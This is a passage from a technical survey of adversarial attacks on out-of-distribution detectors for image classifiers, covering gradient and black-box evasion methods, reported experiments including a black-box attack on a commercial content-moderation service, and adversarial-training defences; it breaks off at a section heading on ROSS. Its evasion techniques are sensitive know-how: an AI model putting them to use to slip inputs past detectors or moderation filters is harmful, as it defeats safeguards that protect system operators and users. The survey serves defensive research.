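Most of the scores in earlier sections have usable gradients. For the negative energy, the gradient is an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities:

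$$\nabla_x \log\sum_k e^{z_k} = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

An attacker therefore raises this score mostly by raising the logits of the most likely classes. The gradient of the Mahalanobis score shows which pixel changes move the features closer to the nearest class mean. Chen and colleagues attack softmax confidence by lowering the entropy of an OOD image's class probabilities, which raises its score, and by pushing an ID image's probabilities towards equality, which lowers its score.

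An attacker who also wants a particular label $y$ can combine the two aims and minimise

$$-\log p_y(x') - \lambda\, s(x')$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the detector counts. Borji uses this form against the Mahalanobis score. If the gradient of one term is much longer than that of the other, it can dominate the search whatever $\lambda$ seems to imply. *TriScore* (2026), which combines energy with two other signals, therefore tests its detector with an attack that first rescales both gradients to length 1.

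### A linear score

Take the simplest possible score, $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, with 3,072 pixel values and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is zero, and its standard deviation is

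$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The aligned change thus shifts the score about 55 times as much, although both images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel. If an OOD image scores 0.5 below the threshold, the aligned change is more than enough to get it accepted, while a random change would need to deviate by almost 29 standard deviations. A detector can therefore be stable under random noise of a given size and still fail under a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

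*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this explanation. With $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, the aligned change moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

The explanation doesn't imply that every linear score is easy to fool. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a linear classifier that researchers built without the weakness, and more input dimensions did not make attacks on it more effective. Whether the attacker's 0.96 is large depends on the normal gap between ID and OOD scores. Suppose OOD images are on average 0.1 darker than ID images wherever the weight is positive and 0.1 brighter wherever it is negative. The gap is then $3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 3.1$, more than three times what the attacker can achieve.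 This gap also grows with $n$, so adding pixels need not help the attacker.

### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network may be nearly linear over the short distance that an attack covers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves this for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest.

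The argument starts with a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ whose weights point in a random direction in $d$ dimensions. The output is typically about $\lVert w\rVert\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ in size, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $x$. A step of length $r$ along the gradient changes the output by $r\lVert w\rVert$, so a step of about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one changes its sign. When $d = 3{,}072$, that step is 1.8% of the length of $x$. The random network behaves the same way, up to a factor that depends on its depth, because its gradient hardly changes over such a short distance.

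*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for networks that don't have to use ReLU. It adds that older geometric arguments show that adversarial examples are common but don't explain why simple algorithms find them so easily. Near-linearity explains this, because a single gradient then gives a good direction for the whole attack.

These proofs cover untrained networks, so the figures of 0.96 and 55 don't transfer to a trained detector. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. They also show that a random network has no adversarial examples if its depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, because it then computes an almost constant function.

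The difference between chosen and random changes holds in practice. Chen and colleagues defeated several detectors with a budget of only 1/255 and ten steps. Attackers take several steps so they can recompute the trained network's gradient, which can change as the input changes. *TriScore* uses 40 steps, and Sehwag and colleagues use 100 to 1,000.

### One more constraint

A common argument holds that a detector does little to stop an adaptive attacker:

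1. A small change can make an ordinary classifier output almost any label the attacker wants.
2. Adding a detector imposes one further condition on the same input, $s(x') \geq \tau$.
3. The attacker can include the score in the objective and optimise both together.
4. An image has thousands of pixel values, so many different changes produce the desired label, and some of them probably meet the further condition too.
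5. An attacker who can fool the classifier can therefore usually fool the classifier and the detector together.

If the input is OOD and the attacker doesn't care which label it gets, the attack is even easier. Every label is wrong, so the attacker only needs a score that passes the detector.

A geometric argument supports step 4. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction that most improves the label objective and the direction that most raises the score. If the attacker moves only along the component of the first direction perpendicular to the second, the score stays the same to first order. For the same limit on the length of the change, the label objective still improves at $\sin\theta$ times its full rate. The attacker keeps the full rate at 90° and half of it at 150°, where the two aims largely conflict. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always close to 90°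 apart.

But this reasoning holds only near one point, and the detector may reject every input within the budget that has the desired label. If a detector accepted only real photographs of the known classes, no small change to an image of a mailbox would make it pass, however many pixels it had. Step 4 is therefore a claim about existing detectors and has to be tested on each one.

Results may also appear to conflict because attackers used different settings. In Borji's attack on the Mahalanobis score, with any $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.02, the images almost always kept the label and passed the detector. At 0.1 they still passed, but only 16% kept the label. Someone who had tried only 0.1 might have concluded that the detector was robust.

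Step 3 can fail if the attacker has no usable gradient. A detector might round the pixel values, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, or use a quantity that is hard to differentiate. One part of the *TriScore* detector divides by the squared length of a gradient, so an attack that uses the exact gradient would need second derivatives. The paper's attack recomputes this divisor at each step but treats it as a constant when calculating the step's direction. Sehwag and colleagues similarly replace complicated preprocessing with a simpler, differentiable function. A missing gradient can stop a standard attack even though inputs that would fool the detector still exist, a problem known as gradient masking.

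A black-box attacker can estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. Doing this in both directions for each of 3,072 pixel values takes 6,144 queries per step, or more than 600,000 for 100 steps. If the attacker instead changes pixels together in 100 random groups, each step takes only 200 queries. Sehwag and colleagues used such grouping to attack Clarifai's content-moderation service. These attacks are harder when a service limits queries or returns only a decision.

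Attackers can avoid queries by using a substitute, but in Borji's tests, replacing the classifier was harder than replacing the detector. His attack also passed a Mahalanobis detector fitted to different data, so the attacker didn't need that detector's exact parameters. But when he made his heavily altered images with one ImageNet network, a second network gave only 10% of them the original label.

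### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples can't be much easier than classifying them. The proof covers systems that either label an input or reject it. Such a system is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an ID input $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either outputs $y$ or rejects. Requiring the correct label on $x$ excludes a system that rejects everything.

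Given such a system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of inputs. For an altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on $\hat{x}$ and, if the system outputs a label, uses that label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and uses the label of that input.

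The search always succeeds when the system is robust on $x$, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The classifier may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but that input's label is also correct:

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The system never accepts and mislabels an input within that distance of $x$. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half that number.

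Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can serve as a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of one it labels differently. Allowing a system to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the perturbation size it can withstand, if computing time is unlimited.

No known method can efficiently search all the images near $\hat{x}$ when the detector is a deep network, so the construction is mainly useful for checking whether published claims are plausible. It needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

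One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues. Their results implied robust detection on at least 81% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 20/255, which would imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 59%. Weak testing was a more likely explanation than a breakthrough, since most of the 14 papers had not tried adaptive attacks.

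The theorem doesn't cover every OOD task, because its definition of robustness starts from ID inputs that have a correct label. A system could satisfy that definition and still accept every OOD image of a mailbox. Robust OOD detection also doesn't imply robust classification. For example, a classifier's training photographs of cats and dogs might all be taken at night, with average brightness below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the OOD photographs are daytime scenes above 0.6. A detector that rejects everything above 0.45 withstands any attack with a budget of 8/255, which can shift average brightness by at most about 0.03, but it doesn't help separate cats from dogs. Near-OOD images are unlikely to differ from ID images so simply.

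The theorem also leaves out some false alarms. If an attacker alters a stop sign so that the system rejects it, Tramèr's definition counts this as a success for the system, whereas Chen and colleagues count it as an error. Finally, the proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Sticker size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels covered, a measure that violates this inequality, so the result doesn't apply directly to patches stuck on road signs.

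## Experiments that attack detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten published detectors and defeated all of them. Those detectors were designed to detect altered ID images, not new classes, but several use the same signals as OOD detectors, such as distances between features. Researchers later used similar attacks against OOD detectors.

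### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner began with an oblivious attack, which looks for a small change that gives an image a chosen label. It minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\,\ell(x')$$

where $\ell$ falls as the logit of the chosen label overtakes the others, and $c$ sets how much the label counts. Six of the ten detectors did much worse on these images than their designers had reported. One of them, a small network that reads a classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of images made by simpler attacks. It caught 81% of the new ones, and only at a threshold that also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

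Carlini and Wagner designed adaptive attacks by including the detector in the attack's objective. One defence they tested gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence, but every attack that targeted the retrained network directly succeeded. The average Euclidean length of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Of the ten detectors they tested, five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two made them noticeably harder only on simple datasets.

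The detector most like an OOD detector measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an image in feature space. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against the oblivious attack, because 80% of the adversarial examples lay in a denser region than the original images. On digits, the adaptive attacker needed changes with an average length of 3.81 to evade it, large enough for people to start noticing.

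Another detector worked on MNIST digits because it picked up changes to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in that dataset and which ordinary attacks alter slightly. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between altered and natural images.

A poorly chosen attack objective can make a weak detector look effective. One detector, which switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary, caught 95% of oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the attack's failure to its objective, which used a quantity computed from probabilities instead of logits, so no value of $c$ balanced its terms. They then defeated the detector with a better objective.

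### Attacks that start from OOD images

Sehwag and colleagues attacked two OOD detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier. The latter learns during training to spread its probability evenly over synthetic outliers. Both thresholds accepted 95% of ID images. The attack took 100 PGD steps towards a randomly chosen label and did not use the detector's score at all. The table gives the share of attacked OOD images that each detector accepted:

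| OOD images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Without an attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images in every dataset. Its good result on noise depends on the network, because with a different architecture it accepted nearly all of the attacked noise.

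The attack must have missed inputs that the calibrated classifier would accept, so the classifier's apparently greater robustness may not be real. The results hardly change when the perturbation budget doubles, and even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack didn't come close to getting every image accepted. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image with an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time. The figure of 47% is therefore a lower bound on the detector's failures. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the attack fell short because the network's gradients were uninformative.

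They also attacked a classifier that its designers had trained to withstand altered CIFAR-10 images. Attacks that started from a CIFAR-10 image produced the attacker's chosen label 22.9% of the time, compared with 54.9% for attacks that started from VOC12 photographs and 87.9% for those that started from noise. The training had covered only images close to ID images, but an attacker can start from other images.

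### Attacking either side

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, followed the gradient of the detector's own score. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data, eight OOD datasets and a budget of 8/255. They altered the ID images to lower their scores, the OOD images to raise theirs, or both. The table gives average AUROCs for three scores on a vision transformer and for OpenGAN, a network trained to tell ID features from outliers:

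| Detector | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| OpenGAN | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |

The detector that performs best on unaltered images performs worst when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are attacked. The last column is a severe test because it in effect doubles the attack budget, and few attackers control every input a system receives. However, the attack on these detectors took only ten steps, so a longer search might further lower the scores in the other columns.

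Azizmalayeri and colleagues also show why the target of an attack matters. The detector in OSAD, an earlier defence, had been tested with attacks on the classifier. Under such an attack its AUROC was 81.3%, but an attack on the detection score lowered it to 54.4%. Sehwag and colleagues did succeed against ODIN with an attack aimed only at a label, because a confident label is all an attacker needs to get an OOD image past a confidence score. The same kind of attack does little to get an ID image rejected, since a confident wrong label also leaves the score high.

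Stoica and colleagues measured how quickly undefended scores fail as the budget grows. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, six OOD datasets from OpenOOD and 40 PGD steps. One of the scores, fDBD, uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. These are the average AUROCs when the attacker alters the OOD images:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
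| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| GEN | 56.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |

Without an attack, MSP had AUROCs of roughly 90% with this architecture in OpenOOD's tests, so changing each pixel value by two grey levels removes most of its advantage over guessing.

An AUROC below 50% is worse than chance. At 3.8%, an attacked outlier gets a higher in-distribution score than a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph in about 96 of every 100 pairs. With the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 99.99% of the attacked outliers. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the system would then reject ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and accept unaltered outliers.

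Altering the ID images instead did less damage on this dataset:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.4% | 48.7% | 27.9% |
| Energy | 72.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% |
| GEN | 72.0% | 52.4% | 26.0% |
| ODIN | 69.1% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
| fDBD | 76.2% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

One plausible reason is that raising a confidence or energy score takes only one high logit, whereas lowering it requires that no class be ahead of the others, and pushing down the top class may raise another. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a budget of 8/255, energy had a lower AUROC when the ID images were attacked (2.1%) than when the OOD images were (5.2%). The Mahalanobis score on Azizmalayeri and colleagues' transformer was also far less robust to attacks on ID images. To lower that score's AUROC, an attacker can move an ID image's features away from the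 class means in many directions, but has to move an outlier's features close to one of the means.

PRO, a detector that alters every input to lower the network's confidence before scoring it, resists attacks on ID images much better than attacks on OOD images. When PRO was combined with GEN on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its AUROC was 56.0% for attacks on ID images and 10.5% for attacks on OOD images.

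### Large changes that keep the label

In Borji's attack with large changes, each step makes the original label more probable. If the altered image is still closer to the original than a set minimum distance, a projection pushes it outwards. On CIFAR-10, this minimum went up to 16, which corresponds to a typical change of about 74 grey levels in every pixel value. By comparison, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 moves the image a distance of at most 1.7. A ResNet-18 kept the original label on all the images, with a confidence close to 100%.

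In a pilot study, five people chose among the ten class names or answered "cannot tell", giving 260 usable judgements. They recognised 85% of the unaltered images, which are small and blurry. When the images were altered, they recognised 63% at a minimum alteration length of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. At 16 they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, but there were only twelve judgements at that length, and the 95% interval for recognition runs from 0% to 25%. The pilot is large enough to show a wide gap between people and the network, but not to measure it precisely. It also couldn't establish whether the attack harms recognition more or less than random noise of the same length, with which people recognised 5% of the images. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, labelled 24% of the most heavily altered ones correctly.

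Borji set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of ordinary images. MSP and energy flagged none of the altered images at any length, as expected for an attack that raises confidence. The Mahalanobis score flagged all of them, even at a minimum length of 1, but caught only 70% of SVHN digits, which are natural outliers. A nearest-neighbour detector that also uses features, but compares only their directions, flagged none of the altered images because their features still pointed the same way as those of the training images.

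The Mahalanobis result held only when the attacker ignored the detector. For image changes of length about 12, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's objective with a weight of 0.001 reduced detection from 100% to 0%. The network still gave every image its original label, and the changes were as large as before. Detection also fell from 100% to 0% for the detector fitted to separate data, but that detector appears to have used features from the same classifier, so this test does not show that the attack works without access to the classifier.

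One variant, with a separate covariance for each class, detected 0% of the images from the adaptive attack when its threshold was set on images not used to fit it. Borji had set the threshold on the same images used for fitting, and with that threshold the variant flagged every attack image but also 77% of ordinary new images.

The high detection rate before adaptation also depends on the architecture. On a small vision transformer trained from scratch, the Mahalanobis score caught 1% of the altered images at a minimum length of 1 and 50% at a minimum of 16. A feature-based detector may miss many of these images even when nobody has tried to evade it. At a minimum length of 12, the same small weight in the objective reduced detection from 43% to zero.

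### A detector reported to resist

Some studies report much better results. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, track how an image's features change at each block of a residual network, recording the size of the change and its angle to a fixed vector. They then train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate ordinary images from adversarial examples using these measurements.

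On CIFAR-10, the forest was trained on one simple, single-step attack and distinguished ordinary images from those produced by seven other attacks with accuracies of 85% to 96%. Some of those attacks were strong, but all were oblivious, meaning that they did not take the detector into account. The result shows that the detector generalises across attacks on the classifier, but it provides little evidence about how well the detector would withstand an attacker trying to evade it.

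Karkar and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker had full access to the classifier but could see only whether the detector flagged an image. The attack started from 1,700 adversarial examples that the detector had caught and used up to 10,000 evaluations on each. It got 16.5% of them past the detector, or 6.8% when the network was trained with an added penalty that keeps the changes between blocks small. In the second, the attacker also knew which features the detector's forest used, and searched for feature values the forest would accept, then for an image that produced them. This worked for 14% of the images on the network trained with the penalty. Karkar and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks do not easily get around the detector, since it still caught about 85%.

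The 85% figure is probably not close to the worst case. A random forest has no usable gradient, so both attacks relied on slow searches, and the search for acceptable features was separate from the search for an image. Karkar and colleagues suggest that an attack designed for random forests, or a different loss, would probably do better. An attacker could also train a differentiable network to imitate the forest, which Karkar and colleagues did not try.

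Their comparison with a Mahalanobis detector strengthens this doubt. On the standard network, the decision-only attack got only 25.7% of the images that the Mahalanobis detector had caught past it. This makes the Mahalanobis detector look fairly robust too, but Borji's gradient attack reduced Mahalanobis detection to zero. The two Mahalanobis detectors were not identical, because Karkar and colleagues passed the distances to a random forest, and Borji's attacker could make much larger changes. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the reported resistance is due to the attack's weak search. The new detector did better than the Mahalanobis detector under the same attack, which is evidence that it is an improvement but doesn't show that it is secure.

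### What the attacker has to know

The AUROCs near zero all come from white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that attackers often didn't need full access to find small changes that fool both a classifier and its detector. They split the MNIST training data in half, trained one protected network on each half and attacked the first using its parameters. The resulting images fooled the second network 98% of the time. This required larger changes, with an average length of 5.3 compared with 2.26 for the direct attack. An attacker who knew the classifier needed only 5% of the training data to build a working substitute for the detector based on feature density.

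There is less evidence on OOD detectors. In their black-box attack on Clarifai's content-moderation service, Sehwag and colleagues took 30 pictures of digits, clothing and noise that the service had rated "safe", and altered them so that it put each one in each of the other four categories, such as "explicit" and "drugs". This took 3,000 queries on average and gave a mean confidence of 70%. But the target was a classifier, and an MSP threshold set on clear ID images might have rejected many pictures at that confidence. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested transferred attacks only on their own defended detector, and Stoica and colleagues tried black-box attacks on ROSS, their smoothing defence. Neither defence failed badly, but these results don't show how an undefended detector would have performed.

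Borji's large changes depend much more on access to the classifier. The changes can be longer than the minimum set for the attack, and on ImageNet photographs a minimum of 30 led to changes about 61 long. The table gives the share of altered images that kept their original label when a different network classified them:

| Data | Minimum length set for the attack | Label kept by another network |
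|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Second-largest tested | 95% to 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 13% to 50% |
| ImageNet photographs | 30 | 10% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100 | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, images made with the transformer transferred worst, at 13% and 16%, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker without the classifier's parameters would need another way to keep the label, probably by making many queries.

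White-box access makes it easier to attack a detector based on a confidence score, but it isn't necessary, because any black-box attack that produces a sufficiently confident label also passes the detector. In the experiments by Borji and by Karkar and colleagues, the attackers who passed a Mahalanobis detector had the classifier's parameters. Neither set of experiments shows that an attacker could pass it without them.

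## Defences: adversarial training, smoothing and certificates

Papers call detectors robust on evidence of very different strength. Some detectors have withstood a few standard attacks, often ones written to fool classifiers. Others have withstood adaptive attacks on their own scores. Others have a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget can move the score past a stated bound, even if the change comes from an attack not yet invented. Without a certificate, the AUROC measured under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC.

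A detector that scores images at random has an AUROC of 50% with or without an attacker. Attacks reduce the AUROC of undefended detectors almost to zero, so a defence can gain nearly 50 points just by making the score depend less on the image.

### Adversarial training with outliers

In adversarial training, a few PGD steps alter each batch of images to raise the loss, and the network then learns from the altered images. Chen and colleagues apply this to ID images and to the outliers of outlier exposure at the same time. Their method, ALOE, minimises

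$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

PGD searches for the change to an ID image that most lowers the probability of the correct label. For an outlier, it searches for the change that makes the class probabilities most uneven, and the weight update then moves them back towards an even split. The trained network can be used with MSP or ODIN as usual.

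Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, give the classifier an extra class for outliers and attack only the outliers. They also choose the outliers with care, since most random pictures are too easy to teach the network much. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, each epoch runs as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and compute the probability of the extra class for each.
2. Sort them so that the pictures the network is most inclined to accept come first.
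3. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on these and on the ID images, using PGD to make half of the outliers in each batch look more like ID images.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ATOM's AUROC was 99.2% on unaltered images and 88.9% when an attacker altered the OOD images. The same attack reduced the AUROC of ordinary outlier exposure from 98.8% to 0.3%. ATOM's FPR95 under attack was 79 points higher without adversarial training and 24 points higher with randomly chosen outliers. ATOM also withstood some changes it had not trained on. When each OOD image came in 75 corrupted versions and only the most ID-like version counted, AUROC was 95.3% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 72.0% with CIFAR-100.

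Azizmalayeri and colleagues separate the detector from the classifier. Their method, ATD, takes features from an already adversarially trained classifier and trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell ID features from outliers. Some of the outliers are real images, and a generator trained alongside the discriminator produces the rest.

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, adapt TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers. TRADES has one term for accuracy on unaltered images and another for stability under attack, so engineers can choose the balance. HALO's loss for an ID image is

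$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta\,\max_{\delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma\,\log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta)$$

The middle term penalises any change in the class probabilities within the budget. The last term doubles the attacker's change and trains the network to output the label $\tilde y$ that an undefended network gives to $x+\delta$. This discourages the network from holding its output constant far beyond the budget, which would reduce accuracy. For outliers, the loss encourages equal probabilities across the classes and includes the same penalty for changes within the budget.

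Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained all these methods on CIFAR-10 with one architecture and attacked each method's own score, using 40 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Training | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
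| TRADES (no outliers) | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

ATOM collapses when the attacker alters ID images, a kind of attack its training did not cover. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that adversarial training on only ID or only OOD data gives no protection against attacks on the other. In the table, however, TRADES, which trained without outliers, withstood attacks on OOD images slightly better than ALOE, which trained on attacked outliers in every batch. The two methods also treat ID images differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers.

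Part of HALO's lead over ATD comes from the training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues built ATD on a classifier trained with extra images, which this comparison left out. HALO leads by 58.8% to 39.6% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are attacked, excluding MNIST, on which ATD does unusually well. When both methods used the extra images, a slightly different network and longer training, HALO led by 59.1% to 51.8%.

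The Tiny ImageNet results are probably somewhat inflated too. The training outliers included none of the test images but were evidently similar to them, since plain outlier exposure separated the Tiny ImageNet images from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.97%, compared with 90.6% for CIFAR-100 images.

None of these methods has scaled well so far. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, no method in the comparison exceeded an AUROC of 50%, the level of a random score, when both ID and OOD inputs were attacked.

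### Generated outliers

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, argue that adversarial training needs outliers close to the ID data. A one-dimensional version of their proof shows why. Suppose ID values have a mean of 0, test outliers have a mean of 4, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any value by 0.5. If the training outliers also have a mean of 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker can get 6.7% of ID values and 6.7% of test outliers misclassified. If the training outliers have a mean of 6, the boundary moves to 3. Attacks on ID values then almost never succeed, but the attacker can get 31% of test outliers classified as ID.

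RODEO makes its outliers from the training images. For a class such as "screw", it looks up words with a similar meaning, such as "nail", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It adds noise to a picture of a screw, and a diffusion model removes the noise while CLIP steers the result towards one of these words or descriptions. A filter discards pictures that still match the original label too well. RODEO then trains the classifier adversarially, with the remaining pictures as an extra class.

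Most of the tests treat a single class as ID and all the others as outliers. On CIFAR-10, AUROC averaged over the ten classes was 87.4% without an attack, 70.2% under 1,000 PGD steps and 69.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The attacker altered both ID and OOD images. The results under attack are well above chance, but the detector still ranks an ID image and an OOD image in the wrong order about three times in ten.

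Generated outliers made little difference on CIFAR-10, where using ordinary ImageNet pictures instead gave an AUROC of 69.3% under a PGD attack. They helped much more on data unlike web photographs. On head CT scans, with a smaller attack budget of 2/255, the AUROC under attack was 68.6% with generated outliers and 1.3% with ImageNet pictures. On photographs of industrial parts, RODEO's AUROC was only 61.5% without an attack and 14.9% with one.

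With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as ID data, RODEO's attacked AUROC was 69.5% and ATD's was 69.1%. In the same tests, Mirzaei and colleagues report that ALOE scored 97.8% without an attack and 5.0% with one. In the HALO comparison, ALOE scored 76.5% without an attack and 35.9% with one. The two comparisons used different OOD datasets and training details, but ALOE's results differ so much between them that attacked scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

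### A defence that improves under attack

Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense (SaGD) needs no outlier set. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train a network to group each class tightly in two curved feature spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic. During training, they attack the ID images and favour weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image.

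The reported results are far better than those of any other defence here. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AUROC was 95.8% without an attack, 94.7% under PGD and 93.0% under AutoAttack. With CIFAR-100 it was 87.3% without an attack and 88.1% under PGD.

An attack that raises AUROC isn't aimed at the detector. Most of the attacks were ten-step versions from a public toolbox, which by default try to change a classifier's label, and Li and colleagues describe none that follows the gradient of SaGD's own distance score. Their other results also suggest that the attacks were poorly matched to the detectors. An undefended Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 73.6% under their PGD attack, whereas in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests an attack on the Mahalanobis score reduced a similar detector's AUROC to zero. One of the five attacks left ATD's AUROC and FPR95 on CIFAR-100 unchanged to the second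 decimal, so it probably had no effect. SaGD may still be a good defence, but these experiments show only that it withstands attacks not aimed at its score.

### PRO: searching for the lowest score nearby

Adversarial training is expensive and has to happen before deployment. Some post-hoc detectors instead perturb each input as it arrives and use what happens to the score. PRO, by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rests on the observation that confidence in an OOD image is usually easier to destroy than confidence in an ID image. It takes a few small gradient steps that lower the score and keeps the lowest value found:

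$$s_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \min\{s(x_0), s(x_1), \ldots, s(x_n)\}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x_t)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier assigns a top probability of 0.97 to both an image of a dog and an image of an unfamiliar object. If perturbing the images to reduce confidence lowers the dog's top probability to 0.95 and the object's to 0.60, a threshold can separate them. ODIN instead perturbs inputs to increase confidence, which can raise the classifier's false confidence in near-OOD images.

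On unaltered images, PRO lowered the average FPR95 of GEN from 41.0% to 29.6% for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and from 42.9% to 19.8% for a network trained to withstand common corruptions. The benefit shrinks as the number of classes grows, because ID scores also become easier to lower. On ImageNet, several other methods did better.

Tests by Stoica and colleagues showed that none of this makes PRO robust to an attacker who alters OOD images. One likely reason is that PRO searches only a small neighbourhood of the input, while the attacker can move the image to a point whose whole neighbourhood scores high.

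### ROSS: a median, a measure of instability and a gate

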